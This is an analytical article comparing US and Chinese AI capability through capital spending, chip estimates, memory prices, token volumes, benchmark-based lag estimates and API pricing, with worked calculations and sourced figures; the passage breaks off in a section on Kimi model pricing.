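# What spending, prices, revenue, token volumes and electricity reveal about national AI capability

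## What commercial indicators are meant to reveal

Commercial indicators of AI capability are business figures that analysts read as evidence of how advanced a country's AI is. The usual ones are spending on data centres, the prices of AI models, company revenue, the volume of text that models process, and electricity supply. People use them mainly to compare the United States and China, the two countries whose developers make nearly all of the most capable models.

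In mid-2026 a reader could draw opposite conclusions from these figures. According to the consultancy Sinolytics, Chinese models were handling more than four times as many tokens (units of text) as US models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. But the rating agency Moody's expected the six largest US cloud companies to invest more than $785 billion in 2026, against $140–165 billion for China's leading technology companies, Caixin Global (2026) reported. Chinese models also trailed the best US models by about seven months on a measure from the research group Epoch AI. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), an August review from the Bank of Finland Institute for Emerging Economies (BOFIT), presents much the same facts together.

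So was China ahead, far behind or slightly behind? It was all three, because the figures measure different things.

### Three targets

An indicator may bear on a country's *frontier capability*, *computing capacity* or *diffusion* of AI. Frontier capability is what the best models of the country's developers can do, released or not. Computing capacity is the AI chips that the country's organisations can run. Diffusion is how widely people use AI across the economy, or how widely people abroad use the country's models.

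Epoch AI's seven-month figure is an estimate of frontier capability. Investment is mostly evidence about computing capacity, and a share of OpenRouter's traffic is evidence about diffusion only among developers who use OpenRouter. A country can easily have slightly weaker models and far fewer chips than another but more users of one particular kind. Price is a large part of the reason. Fortune (2026) described Chinese models as competitive with US ones on capability and far cheaper, and a developer whose task a cheap model can handle has no reason to buy the best one.

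Writers often shift between the different things an indicator is meant to reveal. *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* (Yang, 2026) called tokens "a proxy for capability" for developers, which is a lot to infer from a count of text processed. Zheng Weimin of the Chinese Academy of Engineering was more careful in Global Times' *Token calls exceed 140 trillion* (2026). Zheng pointed out that an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, may use 10, 100 or even 1,000 times as many tokens as a simple question and answer, and nobody would sensibly pay employees by the number of tokens they consume.

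American commentary has the same problem. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that K3 did not have to be the world's best model to disrupt the market, because a near-frontier model costing 40% less would weaken US companies' pricing power. That may well be right, but the argument is about diffusion and revenue, not the frontier capability described in the headline.

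*Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argued that open models make it cheap to deploy AI across factories, logistics and robotics. This, it argued, could give China an advantage that better US benchmark scores would not cancel. If so, diffusion is worth measuring for its own sake, whether or not it indicates model quality.

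### From money to revenue

The indicators measure different steps in a single chain. Money buys chips and power, which are used for training and inference. Training produces models, people use them, and some of that use brings in revenue, which can pay for more chips.

Most of the initial money goes to *capital expenditure* (capex), which is spending on assets that last for years, such as servers, buildings and power equipment. Wages and electricity bills are not capex. The biggest spenders are the *hyperscalers*, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba that run very large cloud data centres.

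AI computing requires both chips and electricity. China is short of chips but well supplied with electricity, as TIME reported. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. Comparing electricity supply alone would give a very different impression.

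The chips then do two main kinds of work. *Training* creates a model by adjusting billions or trillions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's output is good. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer requests. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference with every request. Many chips can do either job, so a company must choose how to divide them between serving customers and training its next model, and a capex total does not show that division.

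A developer can keep a finished model for its own staff, sell access to it through an API, or publish its weights. With an API (a programming interface), customers' software sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, while the weights stay secret. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download and run the model, which is then called *open-weight*. Companies meter API use in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and usually price it in dollars per million tokens read or written.

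Epoch AI notes that frontier US models are closed, while nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Revenue is therefore a weaker indicator of how much Chinese models are used. When a company runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the developer may earn nothing and count no tokens, and the use doesn't appear in OpenRouter's data. Siemens, for example, has been experimenting with Chinese open-weight models in its own systems, according to BOFIT. Chinese developers hope to make money later by selling cloud and support services to such users.

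The table places each indicator on the chain. The timings are rough.

| Indicator | Link in the chain | Input or output | Usual delay | Most direct target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | Money | Input | Runs ahead of models by a year or more where it pays for new buildings; quarterly figures | Computing capacity |
| Electricity and data-centre power | Chips and power | Input | Runs ahead of models by months or years; national totals come out late | Upper limit on computing capacity |
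| Chip rental price | Chips and power | Input | Almost none | Scarcity of computing capacity |
| API price | Between models and use | Output | None: it starts on release day | Diffusion, and the cost of inference |
| Token counts from companies and governments | Use | Output | Weeks or months after a model's release; irregular | Diffusion |
| Shares on routing platforms | Use | Output | Days | Diffusion among developers |
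| Revenue | Revenue | Output | Months after use begins; quarterly or yearly | Diffusion that people pay for |

None of the indicators in the table measures frontier capability directly. Inferring capability from any of them requires a further assumption, such as that more chips make better models or that customers pay more for better ones.

The delays also make many comparisons within a single year misleading. By Moody's count, the six big US providers have about $1.2 trillion of data-centre lease commitments, but more than $820 billion of that is for leases that have not yet started and so run no chips today, according to Caixin Global. The models that led OpenRouter in July 2026 were built with computing power installed earlier, so comparing their token counts with 2026 capex matches output with spending that came too late to produce it.

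A second complication is that the chain crosses national borders. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips and *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some of what US companies spend therefore ends up improving Chinese models. tilmanr and Schaeffer want to know what the gap would look like if US companies slowed down, which cannot be determined from a count of months behind.

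### How far behind, in months

Epoch AI's estimate starts from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Any one benchmark is useful only for a while: early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* gets round this by joining many benchmarks (Epoch AI lists 41) into one scale. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and chooses the values that best fit all the known scores under the rule

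expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The steeper the slope, the more sharply the benchmark separates models of similar strength. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index belongs to Epoch AI, but the paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), had funding and co-authors from Google DeepMind, and Google's models are among those on the scale.

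Epoch AI converts scores into a lag in months by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and finding the last date when the leading US model was no better. Scores within one point count as equal. The time since that date is the lag for that day, and Epoch AI repeats the calculation for every day in its data.

In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first US model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, at 153.5. The best US models before it scored about 150. The lag was therefore five months on the day K2.6 came out. It then grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, when it drops.

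The lag averages seven months across all the days, with a low of four and a high of 14. The high dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The seven-month average was still Epoch AI's newest US–China estimate at the end of November 2026, but its data stop in December 2025. People quote this three-year average as though it were current, as BOFIT did in August 2026.

More recent evidence on the same index suggests a shorter lag. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. This compares open models with closed ones rather than China with the United States, but the two comparisons are nearly the same. After Kimi K3 came out, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary index score of 155.5 for it in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, which places it between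 two OpenAI models from February and March. That implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 months when measured between smooth trend lines fitted to each country's releases.

The difference between those two answers comes from the method. Day-by-day counting starts only when a US release exceeds the Chinese score, whereas a trend line would have crossed that score earlier. The four-month estimate has a similar discrepancy. It corresponds to an average gap of 8 index points, but the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate an 8-point gain would take nearly seven months.

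At that pace one index point is about 26 days, so small errors in a score matter. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is more than nine months of progress. The ranges for most models are skewed upward in the same way, so the difference between two models is probably more certain than either score. Even so, the 4.37-month figure is not precise to two decimal places.

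The estimated gap also depends on the test. On another popular index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, scaling01 put Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. People who compared models' web-page code ranked K3 first, ahead of every US model, but it scored about 39% on the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, where some US models scored close to 90%, as The Decoder reported. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), used its own tests and placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. A Mozilla report then put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months.

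For released models in mid-2026, about five months seems the best single number, and anything from four to eight is defensible.

The true gap in frontier capability is probably larger than the measured one. Developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would inflate Chinese models' scores. The comparison also omits unreleased models. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to a version of its Mythos Preview model on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese laboratories may also be holding models back, but there is even less evidence about theirs.

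All these lags also measure how long ago the US frontier was where China's is now. Estimating how long China will need to reach today's US frontier requires a separate forecast. scaling01's central estimates for China matching Mythos Preview ranged from about 8.6 to 11 months after Mythos Preview's announcement.

Percentage gaps between models are best ignored unless the writer explains the scale. Stanford's AI Index put the top US and Chinese models 2.7% apart, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3% in October. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 scores 155.5, also about 3% below the 160 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But that index has an arbitrary zero point, and adding 1,000 to every score would shrink the gap to 0.4% without any change in either model.

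### Why outsiders use commercial figures

Benchmarks measure frontier capability more directly than capital spending and revenue do, but they don't show how many chips a country has or how many people use its models. Commercial indicators also help because laboratories publish little about how their next models are doing in training, how much computing power they have or what they plan to do with it.

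Outsiders rely on information that companies reveal in the course of business. Epoch AI says Western observers of Chinese laboratories mostly read technical papers and follow the news. It tried a third method, collecting more than 1,600 job advertisements from six Chinese AI companies to see what skills and hardware they wanted. Commercial figures have practical advantages over these methods. OpenRouter's rankings are free and change weekly. Listed companies report every quarter or half-year, and auditors check their annual accounts, so a false number there carries legal risk. Most token counts are unaudited, as are the monthly revenue figures that private companies give to journalists.

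When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, their listing documents disclosed how much they had spent on computing power for research. Epoch AI compared this spending with estimates of what their final training runs cost. It was testing the idea that a company that can learn from others at the frontier should need fewer experiments, and so should use more of its research computing on the final run. MiniMax's accounts fitted that idea, but Z.ai's did not. The documents also did not cover all of 2025, and with only three companies to compare, Epoch AI called the evidence inconclusive.

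## Capital spending and the computing power it buys

Few companies publish as much about their computing as MiniMax and Z.ai did, but the large listed ones report their total capex every quarter. Analysts often start from that total to estimate how many AI chips a country is adding.

### From dollars to chips

The usual unit for the answer is the *H100-equivalent*, which expresses a mixed stock of chips as a number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Epoch AI converts other chips by comparing their top advertised speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so the unit takes no account of differences in memory or networking. The calculation is then

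H100-equivalents added = capex × AI share × server share ÷ price per H100-equivalent.

The AI share is the fraction of capex spent on AI rather than on warehouses, ordinary cloud computing or anything else. The server share is the fraction of that AI spending that goes to computing hardware rather than land, buildings and cooling. Companies always report total capex, sometimes report the server share, and almost never report the AI share.

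The price of computing power has to come from a source other than the accounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of a large AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. One of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, with its share of the surrounding equipment, draws about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A gigawatt can therefore power the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, at a cost of roughly $25,000 each for hardware alone, or $36,000 including the building. If a capital spending figure has already been reduced to the share spent on servers, $25,000 is the right price to use, because $36,000 would count the cost of the building twice.

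Google is a good company to try this on, because it reports a server share. It spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, recorded in a quarterly tally of the biggest US spenders. Google's management said the "vast majority" went into technical infrastructure, and that about 65% of the infrastructure money bought servers and networking equipment. Suppose that 80% of all the spending was for AI. This is a guess, since Google also buys machines for Search, YouTube and ordinary cloud customers. Then

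$51.4 billion × 0.80 × 0.65 ÷ $25,000 ≈ 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

Google's 2025 figures provide a rough test of that estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and that the world's stock tripled that year. If Google's stock grew at the same pace, Google added about 3.3 million for roughly $90 billion of capex. The formula gives only 1.9 million, probably because Google relies heavily on its own chips, called TPUs, and doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on them. To match the 2025 figures, the formula would need a price of about $14,000 per H100-equivalent, which would raise the estimate for the third quarter of 2026 to 1.9 million.

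Even in the best-documented case, the estimate ranges from one to two million, assuming an AI share of 80%. If the share were 60%, both ends of the range would fall by a quarter.

Because of problems like these, Epoch AI estimates total chip sales from Nvidia's revenue, divides them among buyers using analysts' estimates and Nvidia's remarks about its customers, and uses capex only as a check. For example, analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11% in 2024. Keeping that figure for 2025 would have meant that a shrinking share of Meta's capex was going to Nvidia during an AI boom, so Epoch AI raised the figure to about 13%.

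The check works best for Meta and Microsoft, which buy most of their AI chips from Nvidia. Payments to Nvidia reached about 30% of each company's capex in 2024. It works poorly for Google, which uses its own TPUs, and for Amazon, which has the highest capex but spends a large minority of it on things like warehouses.

### The US and Chinese totals

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their forecasts for the whole year add up to $720–740 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. By the end of September they had spent more than $515 billion, or about 70% of the forecast total.

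People most often compare this with Moody's Chinese figure of $140–165 billion a year, a range that covers two years. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* gives it as about $140 billion in 2026 and $165 billion in 2027, up from $65 billion in 2025. The comparison for 2026 should therefore use $140 billion. Moody's US figure, which covers six companies rather than four, is more than $785 billion, between five and six times as large.

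The research firm Rhodium Group reached almost the same figure for China by a different method. It expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, up 103% (Stan, 2026, *China's AI financing gap*). That forecast excludes ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and possibly China's biggest AI spender, because it is not listed. Adding the $70 billion that ByteDance has reportedly considered spending would raise the Chinese total to about $209 billion, and US spending would then be less than four times China's.

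The market research firm TrendForce includes ByteDance in its forecast. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives TrendForce's forecast of capital spending by five US and four Chinese companies as $957 billion in 2026. Subtracting Moody's US figure leaves about $170 billion for the four Chinese companies, but this is a rough estimate because it combines two forecasters' numbers.

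| Forecast for 2026 | Companies | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald, from company guidance | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft | $720–740 billion |
| Moody's, in Caixin Global | Six largest US cloud companies | Over $785 billion |
| Moody's, in Crowdfund Insider | Leading Chinese technology companies | About $140 billion |
| Rhodium, in Stan | 13 listed Chinese companies, AI infrastructure only | $139 billion |
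| TrendForce, in Telecompaper | Five US companies, plus Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent | $957 billion |

US companies are probably spending four to six times as much as Chinese ones. Rhodium's own comparison puts China's AI build-out at 15–20% of the US level, which implies a ratio of about five to seven. For 2025, Rhodium had estimated a roughly tenfold gap in data-centre investment, according to BOFIT (2026), so the gap may be closing if the two estimates cover the same kinds of spending. Trivium China (2026) calculates that China's plan for a national network of data centres comes to about $60 billion a year, so state money would not change this comparison much.

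The Chinese totals also depend much more on forecasts than the US ones. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent a combined 64.7 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. Their second-quarter spending was about twice as much, at 131.9 billion yuan, based on figures in Caixin Global. That brought their total by midyear to only about $29 billion. For Rhodium's sample to reach $139 billion, these three companies would have to spend far more in the second half, or the other companies would have to spend very large amounts.

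A dollar also doesn't buy the same thing in the United States and China. Land and construction are cheaper in China, which raises the number of chips per dollar, but US export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy. Spending figures alone are not enough to determine which effect is larger. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, which suggests that China does not get much more computing power per dollar overall.

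### What capex leaves out

Capex records purchases, and companies can get the use of chips without purchasing them.

Companies can add capacity through a *finance lease*, a long rental that accounting rules treat much like a purchase. The lease takes little cash when the company signs it, so Epoch AI distinguishes cash capex from a broader measure that adds new finance leases. Figures for the same company can use different measures. Fitzgerald's figure of $78.7 billion for Amazon's third quarter includes finance leases, while Amazon's $220 billion forecast for the year covers only cash capex.

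Ordinary cloud rental doesn't appear in the customer's capex. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a ranking of AI developers by capex would miss both. Analysts estimate a renter's computing power by dividing its yearly bill by the cost of renting one H100-equivalent for a year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending about $3.6 billion a year on cloud services at the end of 2024, at around $1.95 an hour per H100-equivalent. With 8,760 hours in a year, that comes to about 209,000 H100-equivalents.

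This rental method can work well. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, it gives 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million that Epoch AI estimates from the electrical capacity OpenAI disclosed. The two methods disagree more for a year earlier, when the rental method gives 506,000 and the capacity method gives 384,000. Rented chips are already included in some cloud company's capex, so adding OpenAI's cloud bill to Microsoft's capex in a national total would count many of the same machines twice.

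Joint ventures also move spending off the books of the company that will use the chips. Meta owns 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Its share of the investment is about $8 billion, so most of the cost will never appear as Meta's capex.

*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Alphabet's quarterly filing that Google's parent company had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, and another $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not started. The purchase commitments alone are 18 times Alphabet's capital spending for the quarter. They cover electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers, and extend past 2031, so they are evidence of what Alphabet intends to run several years from now. Alphabet had also given $98.5 billion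 of guarantees and similar support for other companies' data centres and power equipment. This support may never cost Alphabet anything, but it helps those companies build the facilities.

A company that prepays a chip supplier normally records the deposit as another kind of asset until the hardware arrives, so cash can leave the company well before its capex rises.

Google also makes TPU systems to sell, which it counts as inventory instead of capex. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion nine months later (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). In its earnings release, Alphabet did not explain the increase, but its finance chief linked a build-up of inventory to TPU sales.

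Location matters more when comparing countries, because a company's capex is worldwide and some of the US total pays for data centres outside the United States. Chinese companies have also rented overseas data centres full of Nvidia chips that they could not import, which the US government moved to stop in November 2026. Those chips count towards China's computing capacity because Chinese organisations run them, but the capex belongs to whoever owns the data centre.

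Chips go into service some time after they are sold. Epoch AI assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia books the sale. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter, or about 12 million if it was two. New buildings take far longer. Epoch AI forecast that the first phase of Hyperion, a very large Meta site, would not open until January 2028.

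Delays can reduce capex even when demand hasn't fallen. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

### How much of the growth is memory prices

A company's capex can also rise because the same equipment costs more. This happened on a huge scale in 2026, when prices rose for the memory chips that AI servers need in large quantities. These chips include DRAM, used as working memory; high-bandwidth memory, a fast kind of DRAM packaged with the AI chip; and NAND flash, used for storage.

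Analysts agree that memory is taking a growing share of capital spending but disagree about how much. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (August 2026) put memory at 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated about 30% for 2026, up from 8% in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026).

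Part of the disagreement comes from timing. SemiAnalysis published in April, when it expected DRAM prices to more than double during the year. By August, TrendForce expected contract prices to rise by about 270% for server DRAM and 235% for storage drives. TrendForce also explicitly counts flash storage along with DRAM. SemiAnalysis says Nvidia pays much less for memory than hyperscalers do, which would make the memory in Nvidia's servers cheaper than contract prices suggest.

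The choice between the two estimates greatly affects calculated real growth. Suppose capex was $100 last year and is $198 this year, which is the 98% growth that TrendForce forecast in August. On TrendForce's figures, $93 of the $198 goes on memory. If memory costs 3.7 times as much as last year, the same memory would have cost $25 at last year's prices. Adding the other $105 of spending gives $130, so the quantity of equipment has grown by only 30%.

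Now take SemiAnalysis's share of 30%, and suppose that memory prices have doubled. Memory takes $59, which would have been $30 at the old prices, and everything else takes $139. The total is about $168, so equipment has grown by 68%. In general,

price-adjusted growth = (1 + g)(1 − m + m/r) − 1,

where g is the growth in spending, m is memory's share of this year's spending and r is this year's memory price divided by last year's.

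TrendForce's 68% share for memory in 2027 looks too high, at least for US companies. Google put about 65% of its infrastructure spending into servers and networking in the third quarter, so memory alone would take a larger share than all of that hardware, including processors, does now. TrendForce's numbers also imply that spending on everything except memory will fall slightly in 2027, even under its later, higher forecast of 60% growth in capex. That is hard to believe when companies are still building data centres as fast as they can.

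In the spring, Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of a $190 billion budget, or 13%, to higher prices for memory and other components, according to Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026). SemiAnalysis's share with doubled prices would imply 15%, and TrendForce's figures would imply about 34%. Microsoft's and SemiAnalysis's estimates date from about the same time, though, so they may be close because both reflect expectations that later price rises made outdated.

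If higher prices took the same 13% of the budget at all four US companies, they would account for about $95 billion of the roughly $730 billion planned for 2026. Without that $95 billion, the companies' combined spending would grow 55% from $410 billion in 2025, instead of 78%. About 50–70% seems a reasonable estimate of price-adjusted growth in 2026, which is still very fast.

Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025. This figure is easy to confuse with the previous memory figures, but it measures memory's share of what chipmakers pay for parts and is a poor guide to its share of a data centre's cost.

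Memory prices also make past ratios of computing power to capex less reliable for estimating what new spending buys. Epoch AI estimates that hyperscalers' capex grew by 70% in 2025 while newly installed computing power was 2.7 times the previous year's, because chips had been getting more powerful for their price. In April, SemiAnalysis expected the price of Nvidia's B200 to rise by up to 20% by the end of 2026. Applying the 2025 ratio to 2026 capex would therefore overestimate the computing power added.

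The distortion is smaller in a comparison between countries, since Chinese companies have to buy memory in the same tight market. But it may not cancel out exactly, because Chinese companies that use domestic chips presumably don't benefit from Nvidia's discount.

### How outsiders learn what ByteDance spends

Unlike Alibaba and Tencent, ByteDance does not publish quarterly accounts. Almost everything outsiders know about its capital spending comes from unnamed people talking to journalists.

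The Financial Times reported the first figure for 2026 in December 2025. According to Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* (2025), ByteDance had a preliminary plan to spend 160 billion yuan ($23 billion), up from about 150 billion in 2025. About 85 billion yuan of that was for AI processors, which is more detail than most listed companies provide. Sources said ByteDance might spend much more if it could get more advanced chips.

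*ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported in May that the company's planned spending for the year would rise to at least 200 billion yuan, partly because of higher memory costs, with a larger share of the budget going to Chinese chips. In August, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was considering spending $70 billion in 2026 and had discussed $100 billion for 2027 if business conditions stayed good. ByteDance did not comment, according to 鞭牛士's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026).

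So the reported plan tripled in eight months. The figures for 2025 are also hard to reconcile. Bloomberg's sources described $70 billion as more than double the 2025 total, but if ByteDance spent 150 billion yuan that year, about $21 billion, $70 billion is more than triple. ByteDance may have overspent its 2025 plan, or the later figure may cover more kinds of spending, but outsiders can't tell which.

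Bank lending provides a second source of information. ByteDance sought $20 billion from banks over the summer and expanded the loan to $29.6 billion because of strong demand from lenders, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026). 丁 (2026) reported in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* that the interest rate was among the lowest for a loan of this kind to a Chinese technology company. Banks lending on that scale will have examined the company's finances. The loan therefore shows that ByteDance could pay for a large increase in capex, but its stated use was general corporate purposes, so the company may spend the money on other things.

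The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* attributes the results to three people with knowledge of them. A full year's profit at that rate, plus the loan, would come to about $70 billion. ByteDance could therefore afford the larger plan, but it would use nearly all of that money.

Many of the articles about ByteDance's $70 billion plan repeat the same Bloomberg report, so they add no evidence beyond it. The $70 billion figure is also the upper limit of a plan that was still under discussion more than halfway through the year. The reports can't narrow ByteDance's actual 2026 spending much beyond a range of $30–70 billion. That $40 billion gap is more than a quarter of Moody's total for all the leading Chinese companies.

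### Most AI chips do not serve frontier developers

Even an exact count of a country's AI chips would be weak evidence about its best models, because most AI chips are used for other work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI, the best-documented of the five, had 10–15% of the world total.

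The estimate is reasonably firm for OpenAI, which disclosed its electrical capacity, and for xAI, whose main data centres are well known. Epoch AI is much less sure about the other three. Google said about half of its machine-learning computing went to its cloud business, and the rest was split between its Google DeepMind laboratory and internal uses such as recommendation systems. Outside estimates for Meta in mid-2025 were that about half of its computing went to frontier AI and half to choosing posts and advertisements. These uses are also hard to separate, since a laboratory's research may improve the advertising system too.

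A company's capex is a poor guide to how good its models are. Amazon spends the most, yet neither Amazon nor Microsoft is among the five developers. Meta owned more AI computing power at the end of 2025 than OpenAI rented, and still had to spend heavily to catch up in frontier AI. National totals partly solve this problem, because chips that Amazon buys and Anthropic rents are American whether they are counted under the buyer or the renter.

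Growth rates can also mislead, because frontier developers' computing power can grow faster than total capex as long as they can take a larger share of existing chips. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading developers that together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. They would have about 80% within five years, and after that their growth would depend on how fast the whole industry could build.

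The share of chips that goes to frontier models is not known for either the United States or China. If Chinese companies devoted twice as large a share to frontier models as US companies did, a fivefold gap in total computing power would become a two-and-a-half-fold gap in the computing power used for those models. The five developers Epoch AI covers are all American, and the accounts of Alibaba and Tencent do not include the share for China.

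Large internet companies also tend to do the capital spending in China, while some of the strongest Chinese models come from much smaller developers. DeepSeek's founder said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models", while China's listed technology companies were doubling their spending on AI infrastructure.

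## Prices for using models and renting chips

DeepSeek may not have been able to afford the largest training runs, but in January 2025 it sold access to its R1 model for a small fraction of what OpenAI charged for a comparable model. Many outsiders concluded that DeepSeek needed far fewer chips than its US rivals. Whether the prices support that conclusion depends on how each company's price compared with its costs.

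### What makes up an API price

For a million tokens,

API price = serving cost + margin.

The serving cost includes the chips, electricity and whatever else is needed to run the model. The company has to pay for research, training and staff out of the margin before it makes a profit. The margin is negative when a company deliberately sells at a loss, usually to win customers.

A price can be low because the model is cheap to run, because the margin is thin, or because investors, a parent company or a government are covering a loss. A thin margin can result from either competition or weak demand.

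Outsiders can estimate the cost of serving a model by dividing the hourly rent of a machine by the number of tokens it processes in an hour. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (LMSYS, 2025) describes how an open-source research group ran DeepSeek's model on 96 Nvidia H100s. Each machine of eight chips produced 22,300 output tokens a second, or about 80 million an hour. At $2 per chip per hour, the machine costs $16 an hour, so a million output tokens cost about $0.20, while DeepSeek was charging $2.19 per million for R1's output.

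DeepSeek also published figures for one day of its own service, covering both R1 and V3. The Decoder reported that the service processed 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives the cost as $87,072, assuming a rent of $2 an hour for each H800, the export version of the H100. At R1's prices, the same tokens would have brought in $562,027, about 6.5 times the cost. The real revenue was lower because V3 was cheaper for customers, the website and app were free, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night.

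These are DeepSeek's own numbers, but the LMSYS test makes them believable. At the speeds LMSYS measured, the day's traffic would need roughly $56,000 of chip time, and a real service would need more because of quiet hours and uneven demand. So R1's price was low mainly because the model was cheap to run, and DeepSeek was not subsidizing customers who paid the full price.

### What other hosts charge

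Few companies publish their serving costs, but prices for open-weight models provide another way to check them. Anyone with enough chips can run such a model and sell access to it. Independent hosts did not pay to train the model and gain little from making its developer popular, so they have no obvious reason to sell below cost for long. The cheapest host's price is therefore a rough upper limit on the cost of serving the model.

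The cheapest host's price is only an upper limit on the cost of running an open model, since that host may still be making a good profit, as DeepSeek's accounts suggest. The limit can fail if the host is losing money to gain customers or selling a slightly worse product. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found large price differences among hosts of the same open model and point out that a host can save money by doing the arithmetic at lower precision or accepting shorter inputs. This check doesn't work for closed models, which include most US models, because the developer sets the terms and the price is nearly the same wherever customers buy them.

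Token Monopoly's *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers* lists 22 hosts for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. For 150 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens, the cheapest host charged $204, Moonshot charged $263 and the most expensive host listed charged $315. Moonshot's price was within the range of other hosts' prices, so it was evidently not selling K2.6 far below cost.

The check is weaker for Kimi K3, which Moonshot priced at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A host's price for K3 may include a payment to Moonshot, because K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Almost every cloud host is over that threshold, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. In August, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their K3 revenue,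 according to China Economic Review's *China's Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026).

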